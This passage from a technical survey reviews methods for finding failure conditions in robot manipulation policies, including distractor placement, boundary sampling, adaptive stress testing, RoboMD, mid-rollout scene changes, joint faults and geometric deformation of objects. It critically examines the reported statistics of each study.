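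The tests covered π0, π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, UniVLA and VLA-Adapter on LIBERO, and the first four on a second benchmark, VLA-Arena. The failure rate, averaged over all the distractor's positions, ranged from 15% for UniVLA on LIBERO to 58% for OpenVLA-OFT on VLA-Arena. The failures clustered in regions that differed from one policy to another. If the distractor had been an obstacle that made the task harder for every policy, the maps would probably have been more similar.

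Even so, these failure rates are surprisingly high for LIBERO. π0.5 failed 31% of the time there, whereas Fei and colleagues found that adding objects to the table barely reduced the performance of several policies. This may be because An and colleagues moved the distractor over the whole area where it could be placed, which presumably includes spots close to the target or in the arm's path. Some failures could then be collisions with an obstacle rather than the result of distraction. People later steered the robot through the tasks at many of these positions to collect training data, so the tasks were still possible there.

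To find the blind spots, the search divides the area into a 7 × 7 grid and runs 20 rollouts in each cell, 980 in total. It then gives each cell a log-likelihood-ratio score, which compares two explanations of the results. The first is that the cell has the same failure probability as everywhere else. The second is that it has a higher one. If a cell has c failures in n rollouts and the other cells have C failures in N rollouts, the score is:

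LLR = c ln(p/r) + (n − c) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)) + C ln(P/r) + (N − C) ln((1 − P)/(1 − r))

Here p = c/n is the failure rate in the cell, P = C/N is the rate elsewhere, and r is the rate over all rollouts. If p is no higher than P, the score is zero.

Suppose the policy fails 16 of 20 rollouts in one cell and 240 of 960 in the others. Then the failure rate is p = 0.8 in that cell, P = 0.25 in the others, and r = 256/980 = 0.261 overall.

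- The cell's own results contribute 17.9 − 5.2 = 12.7.
- The other cells contribute −10.5 + 10.9, or about 0.3 before rounding.
- The total is 13.0, so the results are about e¹³, or 440,000, times as likely under the second explanation.

A cell with seven failures in 20 would score only 0.5 against the same 25% background rate. Its failure rate of 35% is higher, but chance could easily produce that difference.

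The search returns the seven highest-scoring cells. Every cell has the same number of rollouts, so the score always increases with the number of failures, and these are the seven cells with the most failures. The formula is more useful for judging how strong the evidence is or for comparing cells with different numbers of rollouts.

### Why equal testing gave the better map

To check the search, An and colleagues built a more detailed reference map with a 14 × 14 grid and about ten times as many rollouts. They compared the two maps using *precision*, the share of the predicted area that is in a real blind spot, and *recall*, the share of the real blind spot that the prediction covers. The F1 score combines the two and is high only when both are high. The table gives averages over the five policies, with 980 rollouts for each method.

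| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random positions over the whole area | 0.366 | 0.490 | 0.410 |
| Adaptive: five rollouts per cell, the rest in the ten worst cells | 0.456 | 0.598 | 0.500 |
| Equal: 20 rollouts in every cell | 0.636 | 0.824 | 0.678 |

An and colleagues suggest that the adaptive method did worse than the one that ignored its early results because it focuses on a few cells too early, based on unreliable estimates. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose seven bad cells out of 49 have a failure probability of 60% and the others have 20%. After five rollouts per cell, about two or three ordinary cells will show three or more failures by chance, and about two of the bad cells will show fewer than three. The ten worst-looking cells will then include only about five of the bad ones. The method uses its other 735 rollouts to measure those ten cells precisely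 and never returns to the bad cells it missed. With 20 rollouts in every cell, the seven cells with the most failures would include six or seven of the bad ones.

The adaptive method would probably find more failures in total, which would raise its score on FATE-VLA's measure. But a map also has to be right about the cells that look safe. A less drastic adaptive method that kept returning to uncertain cells might well beat equal testing at mapping too.

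The poor result for random sampling is harder to explain. An and colleagues suggest that some cells may have had too few rollouts, but 980 random positions give each of the 49 cells 20 rollouts on average, and the chance that a given cell gets fewer than ten is about one in 200. Random sampling should therefore have come close to equal testing. The large gap between them suggests that something else differed, perhaps the way each method ranked its cells. This also makes the size of the advantage over adaptive sampling less certain.

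The choice of a 7 × 7 grid may also have helped, because it lines up with the 14 × 14 reference map, which a real application would not have. Each search cell covers exactly four reference cells. On π0.5, the researchers tried five grid sizes from 4 × 4 to 8 × 8, with 20 rollouts per cell, and only 7 × 7 lines up with the map. The F1 score rose from 0.52 to 0.84 at 7 × 7, then dropped to 0.58 at 8 × 8, even though the finer grid had 300 more rollouts.

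Returning exactly seven cells also makes the prediction too large when a blind spot is small. For UniVLA, the prediction covered the whole blind spot, but 71% of the predicted area was outside it.

An and colleagues next collected successful demonstrations with the distractor inside the predicted failure regions and fine-tuned each policy on them. Overall failure rates fell by a relative 40% to 85%. On LIBERO, π0.5's rate fell from 31% to 16%, and OpenVLA-OFT's fell from 33% to 11%. π0.5's rate dropped to 8% after a second round of searching and fine-tuning, and was 10% after a third.

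These gains are large, but it isn't clear how much of them came from the map. Demonstrations with the distractor at random positions might also have helped, since the policies would still have learned to ignore it. An and colleagues compared their version of π0.5 with versions fine-tuned on other datasets, which doesn't separate the effect of choosing the right positions from that of having any demonstrations with this distractor.

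### Sampling near the boundary

A grid is practical for two coordinates but not for the eight parameters in *ROBOGATE*, which include friction, mass and the number of obstacles. The alternative is to fit a formula for the risk of failure and concentrate tests near the boundary between success and failure, where the robot succeeds about half the time. Tests where it always succeeds or always fails reveal little about where that boundary is.

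The policy in the main experiments was a scripted pick-and-place controller, so the resulting map doesn't describe a VLA. The first stage ran 10,000 simulated tests on each of two arms, a Franka with a two-fingered gripper and a UR5e with a suction gripper. It used Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each parameter's range into as many slices as there are tests and uses every slice once. The Franka succeeded in 33.3% of its tests and the UR5e in 74.3%, though the UR5e's tests left out friction and object size.

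The second stage ran another 10,000 tests on the Franka. It divided the range of each continuous parameter into ten bins, found the bins with success rates between 30% and 70%, and drew new tests from the ranges they spanned. Nearly a third of the tests used slippery objects weighing at least half a kilogram, where success rates changed most sharply.

A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the parameters into a probability, then predicted the risk of failure. Its accuracy was measured by the AUC, the chance that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The second stage raised the AUC from 0.754 to 0.780.

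That is a small improvement for twice as many tests on the Franka, and some of it may not be due to the boundary sampling. *ROBOGATE* gives the same 0.754 for the first-stage model and for a uniform sample of 20,000, so it is doubtful that the comparison used equal budgets. The second stage also covered only 31.1% of the boundary zone, less than the roughly 40% that *ROBOGATE* gives as expected for uniform sampling within the narrowed ranges. One likely reason is that the method treats each parameter separately. Whether a given friction is enough depends on the object's mass, so a range that is borderline on average contains many easy combinations and many hopeless ones.

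The fitted boundary does include that dependence. For an object of mass m in kilograms, the friction coefficient at which the model predicts 50% success is:

μ*(m) = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

This gives a required friction of 0.43 for a 0.1 kg object and 0.82 for a 1 kg object, although the paper's text says 0.62 for the 1 kg object. Above about 1.4 kg, the required friction exceeds 1.2, the highest value tested, so the model predicts that the controller will usually fail whatever the surface.

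*ROBOGATE* also lists four "universal danger zones" in which both arms succeed less than 40% of the time. These are neighbouring ranges of mass, so they form one zone of objects heavier than 0.935 kg. The Franka's success rate falls from 21.4% to 6.6% across this zone, while the UR5e's stays between 25% and 31%. Because the tests used only one scripted controller, they can't show whether a better one could lift these objects or whether some are too heavy for the grippers.

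### Zero successes do not make a map

*ROBOGATE* also includes a separate set of 68 fixed scenarios for VLAs. Octo-Small, a model with 27 million parameters, failed all of them, missing the grasp in 54 and colliding in 14. The scripted controller succeeded in all 68.

Octo-Small failed even the 20 ordinary scenarios, with standard objects and normal lighting, so the difficult lighting or clutter in the other scenarios can't explain its failures, and there is no boundary between success and failure to map. *ROBOGATE* attributes much of the failure to a mismatch between the real camera images Octo-Small learned from and the screen captures of a simulated scene it received here. The other six VLAs also scored 0%, including a version of GR00T-N1.6 that scores 97.65% on LIBERO after fine-tuning for it. That result shows how badly a policy can do in a simulator it wasn't trained on, but it doesn't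 identify which scenes are risky where the policy normally works.

When *ROBOGATE* appeared, its boundaries had not been checked on a real robot. The paper proposes 500 trials on a physical Franka, with scenes from both the safe and the dangerous regions, to test whether the friction and mass thresholds carry over. It nevertheless recommends limits for deployment, including a friction coefficient above 0.49. The simulated robot succeeds only half the time at that value, so a real robot that matched the simulation perfectly would still drop or miss about half the objects at the limit.

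## Adversaries that act over several steps

The searches described so far choose a scene and then run the policy without intervening. An adversary that acts over several steps can respond to what has already happened. For example, it might nudge a bowl when the robot has reached halfway to it, wait for the arm to correct its course and then nudge the bowl again.

The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of control cycles. Three choices in each of thirty cycles give 3³⁰ sequences, or about 200 trillion. CMA-ES could treat the thirty choices as scene parameters, but it would fix them all before the rollout began and learn only from the final score. Multi-step adversaries therefore usually rely on reinforcement learning, which improves a series of decisions by trial and error and can use what happens at each step.

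### Adaptive stress testing

Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and others developed adaptive stress testing to examine software that helps aircraft avoid collisions. In the fullest account, *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) define the adversary's task as follows:

- The *state* is the condition of the whole simulation at that moment, including the system under test.
- The adversary's *action* is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's next step. A separate model gives the probability of each disturbance.
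- The *reward* at each step is the logarithm of that probability. At the end, the adversary receives a fixed bonus if the system failed. If it didn't fail, the adversary loses points according to the miss distance, a measure of how far the run was from a failure.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely sequence that ends in failure scores highest. Lee and colleagues include probability because a hostile enough adversary can nearly always cause a failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the test car's lane at the last moment, but the resulting crash reveals almost nothing about how well the test car drives.

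Suppose a robot reaches for a bowl in three steps. At each step, the bowl has a 90% chance of staying still, a 9.9% chance of moving 1 cm and a 0.1% chance of moving 20 cm. The bonus for a failure is 20, and the miss distance is in centimetres.

| What happens to the bowl | Result | Probability | Sum of logarithms | Final reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm nudge, still, 1 cm nudge | failure | 0.88% | −4.7 | +20 | 15.3 |
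| still, 20 cm shove, still | failure | 0.08% | −7.1 | +20 | 12.9 |
| still, still, still | success, 3 cm from failing | 72.9% | −0.3 | −3 | −3.3 |

The two nudges score higher than the shove because they are about 11 times as likely. The bonus also has to be large enough, because without it the nudges would score −4.7 and the undisturbed rollout −3.3, and the adversary would do best by leaving the bowl alone. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) describe this problem in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* and address it with an algorithm that returns to promising earlier states and explores from there. In a simulated pedestrian crossing, it found collisions that other reinforcement learning methods missed, without using the distance between car and pedestrian as a guide.

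*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) points out that the most likely failure sets an upper limit on the likelihood of every other failure. This limit applies only to individual failure sequences; a thousand others, each half as likely, would together be a much bigger risk. The limit also holds only if the search has found the most likely failure, and the paper acknowledges that the search can get stuck at a local maximum.

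An extension of the method runs the tested system and a baseline in parallel and looks for disturbances that make only the tested system fail. Lee and colleagues used it to compare a new collision-avoidance system with the older one. For a robot, the baseline's success would also show that the task was still possible.

The 2020 paper *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* comes closer to robot policies. Its adversary alters the controller's camera image at every step.

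### How RoboMD searches

*RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2026) uses reinforcement learning to test manipulation policies. A second policy learns which changes to the scene are likely to make the target policy fail.

The tester first runs the target policy under known changes, such as a red table or a dimmer light, and labels each rollout as a success or a failure. A network then converts the camera image and a short text description into 512 numbers. These numbers give the rollout's position in an *embedding*, a space in which distance is supposed to reflect similarity.

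Training pulls rollouts with the same outcome together in the embedding and pushes rollouts with different outcomes apart. A pair at distance d adds d to the training loss if the outcomes match and max(0, m − d) if they differ, where m is a chosen margin. With m = 1, two failures 0.8 apart add 0.8, and a failure and a success 0.3 apart add 0.7. The failure and success add nothing once they are at least 1 apart.

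The second policy then moves through this space:

1. It chooses a point in the embedding.
2. The program finds the nearest labelled rollout and looks up whether it failed.
3. A failure earns K/(1 + δ) − 5n, where K is a constant, δ grows with the distance from the labelled rollouts, and n counts how many times in a row the policy has made the same choice. A success earns a negative reward.

If K is 100, the reward is 100 for a failure at a labelled point and 50 for one at δ = 1. Each consecutive repeat reduces the reward by another 5 points, which makes the policy less likely to keep repeating the same failure.

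No robot moves during this training, even in simulation. A simpler version, for a fixed list of changes, does alter the scene step by step. It might turn the table black, then halve the light, then resize the table, until the target policy fails. Both versions choose scenes only between rollouts, so neither pushes an object while the arm is reaching for it.

The search looks up the outcome of each new scene by taking the result of its nearest neighbour among the labelled rollouts. This takes little compute, but the search can't discover a kind of failure if the labelled rollouts contain no sign of it.

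RoboMD ranks a change that the tester has never tried by placing it in the embedding and calculating how strongly the second policy favours that point. The ratio between two such values predicts which change will be worse, and the distance to the nearest labelled rollout indicates how far to trust the prediction. For a fixed list of changes, RoboMD outputs a probability for each one.

Sagar and colleagues call these outputs failure likelihoods, but they are the probabilities that the second policy will choose each change, and they add up to 100% over the list. They can rank the changes, but they don't estimate how often the robot will fail. If the target policy failed every time under all 21 changes on a list, each change might get only about 5%.

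### How accurate the rankings are

In the main test, Sagar and colleagues formed 500 pairs, each with one successful and one failed case, and counted how often each method ranked the two correctly. Guessing would give 50%. The first three rows show RoboMD's embedding with different reinforcement learning algorithms, from which the researchers chose PPO.

| Method | Lift a cube | Square nut on a peg | Pick and place |
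|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMD with PPO | 82.3% | 84.0% | 76.0% |
| RoboMD with A2C | 74.2% | 79.0% | 72.0% |
| RoboMD with SAC | 51.2% | 54.6% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o, given five examples | 57.4% | 48.6% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.0% | 36.4% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 32.0% | 24.6% | 57.4% |

The vision-language models are weak baselines, partly because they date from 2024. Qwen2-VL also scored 24.6%, so far below chance that reversing its answers could have given about 75%. Something probably went wrong with the prompts or the scoring.

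It would be more useful to compare against the embedding network's own classifier, which already predicts success or failure and could have ranked the same pairs by itself. Without that baseline, it isn't clear what reinforcement learning adds.

RoboMD's accuracy ranged from 61.5% to 88.0% across four simulated tasks and five kinds of target policy, all of them small and trained for individual tasks. Sagar and colleagues also ran RoboMD on π0, SmolVLA and GR00T, but for those they report the number of failure modes it found (one or two each) rather than its accuracy.

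RoboMD's accuracy on 21 unseen changes was 61%, 68%, 80% and 74% on four simulated tasks, each with a different target policy. The method seems to generalise, but not reliably enough to replace rollouts. On a physical UR5e arm, it correctly ranked bread, an untried object, against a red cube, a milk carton and a Sprite. If the other three were already in the right order, a random guess would have placed the bread correctly one time in four.

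### Fine-tuning on the worst changes

Sagar and colleagues then used RoboMD to choose which changes to fine-tune a cube-lifting policy on. The table shows the policy's accuracy after fine-tuning on different sets of changes.

| Fine-tuning data | Size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.9% |
| Changes ranked highest by RoboMD | 1.29 GB | 92.8% |
| Three failures | 1.29 GB | 75.4% |
| Five failures | 2.15 GB | 81.3% |
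| Six failures | 2.58 GB | 64.8% |
| All failures | 9.00 GB | 85.5% |

With equal amounts of data, RoboMD's selection beat the other set by 17 points. It also beat the full set, which was seven times as large. The paper's text says the 85.5% result came from fine-tuning on randomly selected failures, but both of its tables label that row as all failures.

Adding a sixth failure reduced accuracy by more than 16 points, to below where the policy started, so results may vary a lot between training runs and the gain may not be reliable. A tester who already has labelled rollouts for each change could also use a much simpler method, which is to count the failures and train the policy on the three changes that caused the most. Sagar and colleagues didn't test this, and RoboMD would need to do better than it to justify the extra training, which took about 12 hours per task on a high-end graphics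 processor.

### Changing the scene during a rollout

Changing the scene before a rollout tests whether a policy can work in the altered scene, while changing it during the rollout also tests whether the policy can abandon a movement that no longer makes sense. This is harder for policies that output chunks of actions, because the arm may carry out several queued actions before the policy receives a new image.

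Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) built *LIBERO-MAX* to measure the effect. Each of its 8,000 cases has two rollouts with identical actions until the gripper first comes close to the relevant object. The scene then stays the same in one rollout and changes in one of eight ways in the other: the target or its destination moves, the camera shifts, the image becomes noisy, the lighting or colours change, irrelevant objects appear, or an obstacle blocks the way.

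Success rates fell for all fourteen policies when something changed, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. π0.5's fell from 79.7% to 65.7%, and OpenVLA-OFT's from 64.3% to 43.2%. The starting rates are well below the policies' usual LIBERO scores because the cases come from LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO, whose scenes already contain changes.

The percentage-point drop in success rate can make a weak policy look robust. SmolVLA had the smallest drop, from 26.1% to 15.0%, but it failed in 56.1% of the cases it had solved without the change. For MolmoAct2, which had the highest success rate after the change, that share was 20.8%.

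Some of the failures may have been unavoidable. Automated checks confirmed that moved objects had support, stayed within the workspace and didn't collide with anything, but Zhang and colleagues had not finished their human audit of whether the tasks remained feasible. This uncertainty matters most when the target moves, which was the most damaging change for 11 of the 14 policies. Shifting the camera or adding noise to the image leaves the objects in place, yet these changes still lowered π0.5's performance by an average of 23 points.

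Getting new images more often didn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues varied how many actions four policies carried out before getting a new image, and the changed rollouts did worse at every setting. π0.5 lost about 13 points whether it got a new image after two, four or eight actions.

### Whether the timing matters

The main LIBERO-MAX comparison doesn't separate the difficulty of the new scene from the effect of the scene changing partway through a task. For camera shifts, Zhang and colleagues added a third condition in which the camera is in its new position from the start. The table gives success rates over 1,000 cases per policy.

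| Policy | Camera never moves | Moved from the start | Moves during the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

The late change did less damage on average, presumably because the arm had already made progress using the familiar view. But in 84 cases, a policy succeeded with the camera fixed in either position and failed only when the camera moved between them. Static tests of both views would have missed those failures, though each result comes from a single rollout, so some may be due to chance.

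Pakdamansavoji (2026) extended the comparison to more kinds of change in *CALVIN-MAX*, a benchmark in which the robot carries out up to five instructions in a row. Each case has three rollouts that are identical until the affected instruction begins. In the first, nothing changes. In the second, the change is present when the instruction begins, and in the third, it arrives while the arm is moving. On average, ten policies lost 9.3 percentage points when the change was present from the start and 6.9 when it came later.

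The difference came from changes to what the robot saw, which reduced performance by 5.4 points less when made in mid-motion. For physical changes, such as moving the target or pushing the arm, Pakdamansavoji found no detectable effect of timing (−0.6 points, with an interval from −2.2 to +0.9). Resetting the arm and the policy's memory to their state at the start of the instruction removed the advantage for every policy, which supports the explanation that earlier progress helps.

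This benchmark also has better evidence that its tasks remain possible. An author examined 400 cases from one policy, knowing the change but not the result. The author judged none impossible and was unsure about two.

The change can also cause failures later, which a crash test that stops at the first success would miss. Even when a policy completed the affected instruction both with and without the change, the change made it 5.0 to 16.8 percentage points less likely to complete the next one.

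### Faults in the arm itself

The disturbance can also come from the robot. *Taming VLAs Under Robot Execution Errors* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026) introduces RoboStress, a benchmark in which the simulated joints don't move exactly as the policy commands. It models friction, flexing joints, errors in compensating for gravity, and backlash, the play between gears that lets a motor turn briefly without moving the arm after the motor reverses direction. Because backlash depends on the previous movement, adding random noise to the policy's commands doesn't reproduce it well.

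The benchmark combines these errors into seven scenarios on the forty LIBERO tasks, with 20 rollouts per task in each scenario.

| Scenario | π0.5 | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| No added fault | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| Backlash grows during the rollout | 83.4% | 75.5% |
| Wear in the elbow joint | 55.6% | 43.9% |
| Friction grows during the rollout | 54.1% | 46.1% |
| Heavy object in the gripper | 44.1% | 42.3% |
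| Wear in the three shoulder joints | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| Worn gears in every joint | 33.2% | 26.8% |
| Worn gears and bearings in every joint | 29.5% | 23.0% |

Over the seven faults, π0.5 averaged 49.1% and π0 averaged 41.7%. A policy can therefore fail about half the time in scenes that look ordinary.

The averages depend heavily on how severe Lee, Baek and colleagues made each fault. They compared a new physical arm with a year-old one and found nearly the same average gap between commanded and actual movement (32.9% and 35.0% on their normalised scale). π0.5 succeeded in 43% of rollouts on each arm. Two arms are too few to say much about wear in general, but a year of use isn't always as damaging as the worst simulated scenarios.

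### Searching for the worst moment

LIBERO-MAX and CALVIN-MAX choose the moment of a change by rule, and RoboStress follows preset schedules. None of them uses earlier failures to pick a worse moment, and no published study appears to search over timing for a fixed manipulation policy. Such a search could still be useful despite the average results from CALVIN-MAX, because timing could matter a great deal for one policy in one scene even if it had no effect on average.

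A rollout with thirty control cycles and eight possible changes per cycle allows only 240 single disturbances, so a tester could try them all. Two disturbances give 28,680 pairs, and an adversary that learns from earlier attempts starts to make sense. It would have to return to the same moment repeatedly, but restoring a saved state in CALVIN can introduce errors of up to 1 cm. Pakdamansavoji therefore replays every action from the beginning.

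Robot training already uses adversaries that act during a rollout. In *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2019), people disturbed a robot's grasps, and the robot learned to grasp more successfully than one that trained alone. In *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation* (2020), a second arm learned to keep the first from picking up a block, for instance by stretching across its path.

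A crash test would need to limit such an adversary. If the search could move the bowl at any time, it would soon learn to move it just as the gripper closed, when no controller could react. The probability term from adaptive stress testing would help by penalizing precisely timed shoves, but it requires an estimate of how often people bump into things near a working robot. LIBERO-MAX and CALVIN-MAX don't provide one, since their disturbances were chosen for coverage rather than frequency.

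## Searching over object shapes

The searches described so far move objects, lamps and cameras but leave the objects' shapes unchanged. Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, vary an object's shape while keeping the task the same. Their method, GRT, bends and stretches a 3D model of an object until a policy that could handle the original starts to fail. They call the resulting objects CrashShapes.

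One of the four policies tested, Contact-GraspNet, is a network that takes surface points measured by depth cameras and proposes gripper positions for picking up an object. Two others insert a USB plug into a socket, and the last opens drawers. None of the four is a vision-language-action model (VLA).

### How the search deforms an object

A mesh describes an object's surface as many small triangles. GRT selects a few of their corners as *handle points*, which the search moves, and others as *anchor points*, which stay in place. Moving the handles alone would pull spikes out of the surface, so a solver spreads the change over the surrounding triangles.

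The solver gives each triangle a 3 × 3 matrix that describes how it should stretch and turn. Neighbouring triangles share corners, so they can't all follow their matrices exactly. The solver therefore looks for the corner positions V that minimise the total mismatch:

‖LV − ∇ᵀAJ‖² + λ‖V_anchor − T_anchor‖²

J is the collection of matrices, and L, ∇ and A come from the original mesh. T_anchor holds the anchors' fixed positions, and a large λ keeps the anchors close to them. The program then adjusts J in small steps until the handles reach the target positions from the search. One deformation takes about 22 seconds.

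To choose the handles, a program marks 25 well-spread points on the mesh and renders the mesh from four angles. The vision-language model GPT-4o receives the pictures and the points' coordinates, and proposes groups of points to move together. For a bowl, it proposed one group for widening or narrowing the rim, one for changing the side profile and one for changing the depth. Given a second prompt, GPT-4o picks the best group based first on whether similar objects exist in the real world, and second on whether moving those points is a good way to make a grasping policy fail. GPT-4o sometimes chose poorly on manufactured parts such as USB connectors, so a person can choose the handles instead.

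The search runs for ten rounds and tests ten shapes in each. It adds random noise to half of each shape's handles, runs the policy on the new shapes, and fills the next round with copies of the ones on which the policy did worst. Leaving the other half unchanged preserves features that already cause failures. Like CMA-ES, the search needs only a score for each candidate. A full search takes between half an hour and four hours on one graphics card.

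Each score is an average over simulated rollouts from varied starting positions, with 64 rollouts for grasping, 128 for insertion and 4,096 for drawers. Chance affects these scores much less than those of Zhao and colleagues, who used four rollouts per scene.

The user can also limit how far the handles move on average. If the average exceeds the limit, the program scales all the movements down by the same factor. Suppose the limit is 2 mm and the search moves one handle by 6 mm and another by 2 mm. The average is 4 mm, so the program halves both movements, to 3 mm and 1 mm. A single handle can still move further than the limit.

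### Results in simulation

The table shows the drop in performance on the worst shape each search found, and the number of rounds it took to halve performance. In the rows marked "small changes", the search limited average handle movement.

| Task | Who chose the handles | Drop on the worst shape | Rounds until halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping | GPT-4o | 76.3% | 7.3 |
| Grasping | person | 63.4% | 9.1 |
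| Grasping, small changes | GPT-4o | 58.3% | 9.2 |
| Insertion, position readings only | GPT-4o | 67.4% | 9.0 |
| Insertion, position readings only | person | 74.0% | 8.0 |
| Insertion, position readings only, small changes | person | 60.9% | 6.0 |
| Insertion, depth cameras | GPT-4o | 77.7% | 6.0 |
| Insertion, depth cameras | person | 71.7% | 10.0 |
| Insertion, depth cameras, small changes | person | 43.4% | 10.0 |
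| Drawer opening | GPT-4o | 61.9% | 10.0 |
| Drawer opening | person | 98.9% | 6.0 |
| Drawer opening, small changes | person | 44.7% | 10.0 |

These drops are relative, so a 76.3% drop would lower the success rate on an object from 80% to 19%. A count of 10.0 can also mean that performance never halved, as in the two rows where the drop stayed below 50%.

The grasping figures are averages over 22 household objects that Contact-GraspNet could pick up at least 25% of the time in their original shape. A grasp counted as a success only if the object stayed in the gripper while the robot lifted it and shook it sideways.

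Reporting the worst of 100 shapes exaggerates the drop in success most for objects that were already difficult. If the policy succeeded 25% of the time on an object and none of the 100 shapes made a difference, the worst result would typically be about 8 successes in 64, or 12.5%. Goel and colleagues would call that halving a catastrophic failure. For an object with 80% success, luck alone would produce a drop of only about 16%. The average drop of 76.3% is too large to be entirely luck, but luck probably accounts for some of it.

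One insertion policy receives only 24 numbers about the positions of the arm and the target. None of them describes the plug's shape, so the policy's failures can't be errors of perception. The movements that worked for the original plug fail with the new one, for example because it rotates in the gripper when it touches the socket. Handles chosen by a person lowered this policy's performance more than GPT-4o's did, while the reverse was true for the policy with depth cameras.

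These differences may not mean much. The round counts for insertion and drawers are all whole numbers, which suggests that each row reports a single search. With position readings only, the search limited to small changes halved success after six rounds, while the unlimited search took eight even though it could have tried the same shapes.

For drawers, the score is how far the drawer opens, up to 39 cm, so the search can distinguish slightly worse results from much worse ones. With handles chosen by a person, the search found a shape on which the drawer hardly opened. The paper's text describes this failure as immediate, but its table shows that performance took six rounds to halve.

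### How much the guidance adds

Goel and colleagues repeated the grasping test with simpler ways of choosing the handles and moving them.

| Handles | Movements | Drop on the worst shape | Rounds until halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | random | 63.3% | 10.00 |
| Random choice | optimised | 68.4% | 8.95 |
| All candidate points | optimised | 71.4% | 8.91 |
| GPT-4o's choice | random | 65.1% | 10.00 |
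| GPT-4o's choice | optimised | 76.3% | 7.32 |

Deforming objects at random and keeping the worst result produced most of the drop without GPT-4o or an optimiser. This gave 63.3%, about the same as optimising with handles that a person had chosen. GPT-4o's handles added 7.9 points when the movements were optimised, but only 1.8 when they were random.

The round count of 10.00 for both random methods is doubtful. Since the average drop exceeds 60%, many of the 22 objects must have lost more than half their success, and it is very unlikely that none of them reached that point before the last round. The drops are therefore a safer basis for comparison than the round counts.

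### Trials with printed objects

The researchers then 3D-printed four CrashShapes and tested them on physical arms, with 40 trials per plug on an xArm 6 and 20 per grasped object on a Franka. For each plug CrashShape, they also fine-tuned a separate policy on that shape and the original plug, in simulation only. The ranges are 95% Wilson intervals.

| Object | Original shape | CrashShape | CrashShape after fine-tuning |
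|---|---|---|---|
| USB plug, first shape | 36 of 40 (77–96%) | 9 of 40 (12–38%) | 36 of 40 (77–96%) |
| USB plug, second shape | 36 of 40 (77–96%) | 22 of 40 (40–69%) | 33 of 40 (68–91%) |
| Mustard bottle | 16 of 20 (58–92%) | 6 of 20 (15–52%) | – |
| Screwdriver | 18 of 20 (70–97%) | 7 of 20 (18–57%) | – |

Success with the plug fell from 90% to as low as 22.5%, and fine-tuning restored it to 90%. The intervals for the original shape and the CrashShape don't overlap in any row, so the drops are real for these four shapes. The simulator predicted the plug results well. Its success rates were 96% for the original and 25% and 45% for the two CrashShapes, compared with 90%, 22.5% and 55% on the physical robot.

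The change of material can't explain the drops, because the original plug was also 3D-printed. The project page for *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* shows that the original bottle and screwdriver were also 3D-printed. The fine-tuned policies succeeded with both deformed plugs, so a robot can insert them.

Four shapes from three objects are too few to estimate what share of the failures found in simulation would recur on a real robot, especially since the researchers chose which shapes to print. They also printed no randomly deformed objects for comparison, so these tests don't show whether the search found unusually bad shapes or the policies struggle with almost any new shape.

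### Repairing one shape and coping with new ones

In simulation, fine-tuning raised success from 25.0% to 87.8% on the first deformed plug and from 45.0% to 93.8% on the second. Fine-tuning the depth-camera policy on five CrashShapes at once raised its success on those five from 31.3% to 81.3%. The researchers tested each policy on shapes from its own fine-tuning data. They give no result for how the policy fine-tuned on the first plug performs on the second.

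They say the repairs preserved performance on the original plug, which is true of two of the three. The policy fine-tuned on the first CrashShape fell from 96% to 87.5% on the original plug in simulation, a bigger drop than chance would usually produce with 128 rollouts each. Some loss is unsurprising because the policy has no information about the plug's shape, so it has to find movements that suit both plugs.

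In *Correcting Persistent Failures in Point-Cloud Grasping Policies using Human Demonstrations*, Unni Krishnan, Rengarajan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar repair experiment on grasping and measured how quickly the benefit fades as test cases move away from the training cases. They used reinforcement learning to train a policy for a simulated gripper, starting from Contact-GraspNet's grasps, and collected the cases it kept failing. A person in virtual reality then showed where to grip the object in 58 of these cases, and the researchers retrained the policy with those demonstrations.

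| Test cases | Without demonstrations | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| The cases shown to the person | 24.0% | 45.2% |
| The same objects in other difficult positions | 21.6% | 32.6% |
| Other objects of the same kinds, in difficult positions | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| Kinds of object absent from training | 83.1% | 85.2% |

The gain from the demonstrations was 21 points on the demonstrated cases, about ten on related ones and indistinguishable from zero on new kinds of object. The gain on related cases may be overstated, because the researchers used the original policy's failures to select the difficult cases. A fresh training run without demonstrations scored 26.1% on the difficult cases the demonstrator never saw, compared with 23.2% for the runs used in the selection. The new kinds of object were ordinary test objects on which the policy already did well, so it had less room to improve.

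GRT is too slow to supply deformed versions of thousands of training objects. Goel's master's thesis, *Red and Blue Teaming for Robust Manipulation Under Geometric Robustness* (2026), introduces CrashGen, which produces a deformation in seconds instead of hours. CrashGen is a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an output in small steps. Goel trained it on deformations that GRT had found. It takes the surface points of a new object and outputs movements for the handles, and the same kind of solver as before then deforms the mesh.

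CrashGen found failure-causing shapes for over 80% of the objects it had not trained on. Goel then fine-tuned one version of Contact-GraspNet on a mixture of original and deformed objects and another on only the originals. On held-out objects, the mixture improved grasp success by up to 21% in simulation and 30% on a physical robot. These gains are much better evidence of general improvement than the repaired plugs, because the policy had not trained on the test objects.

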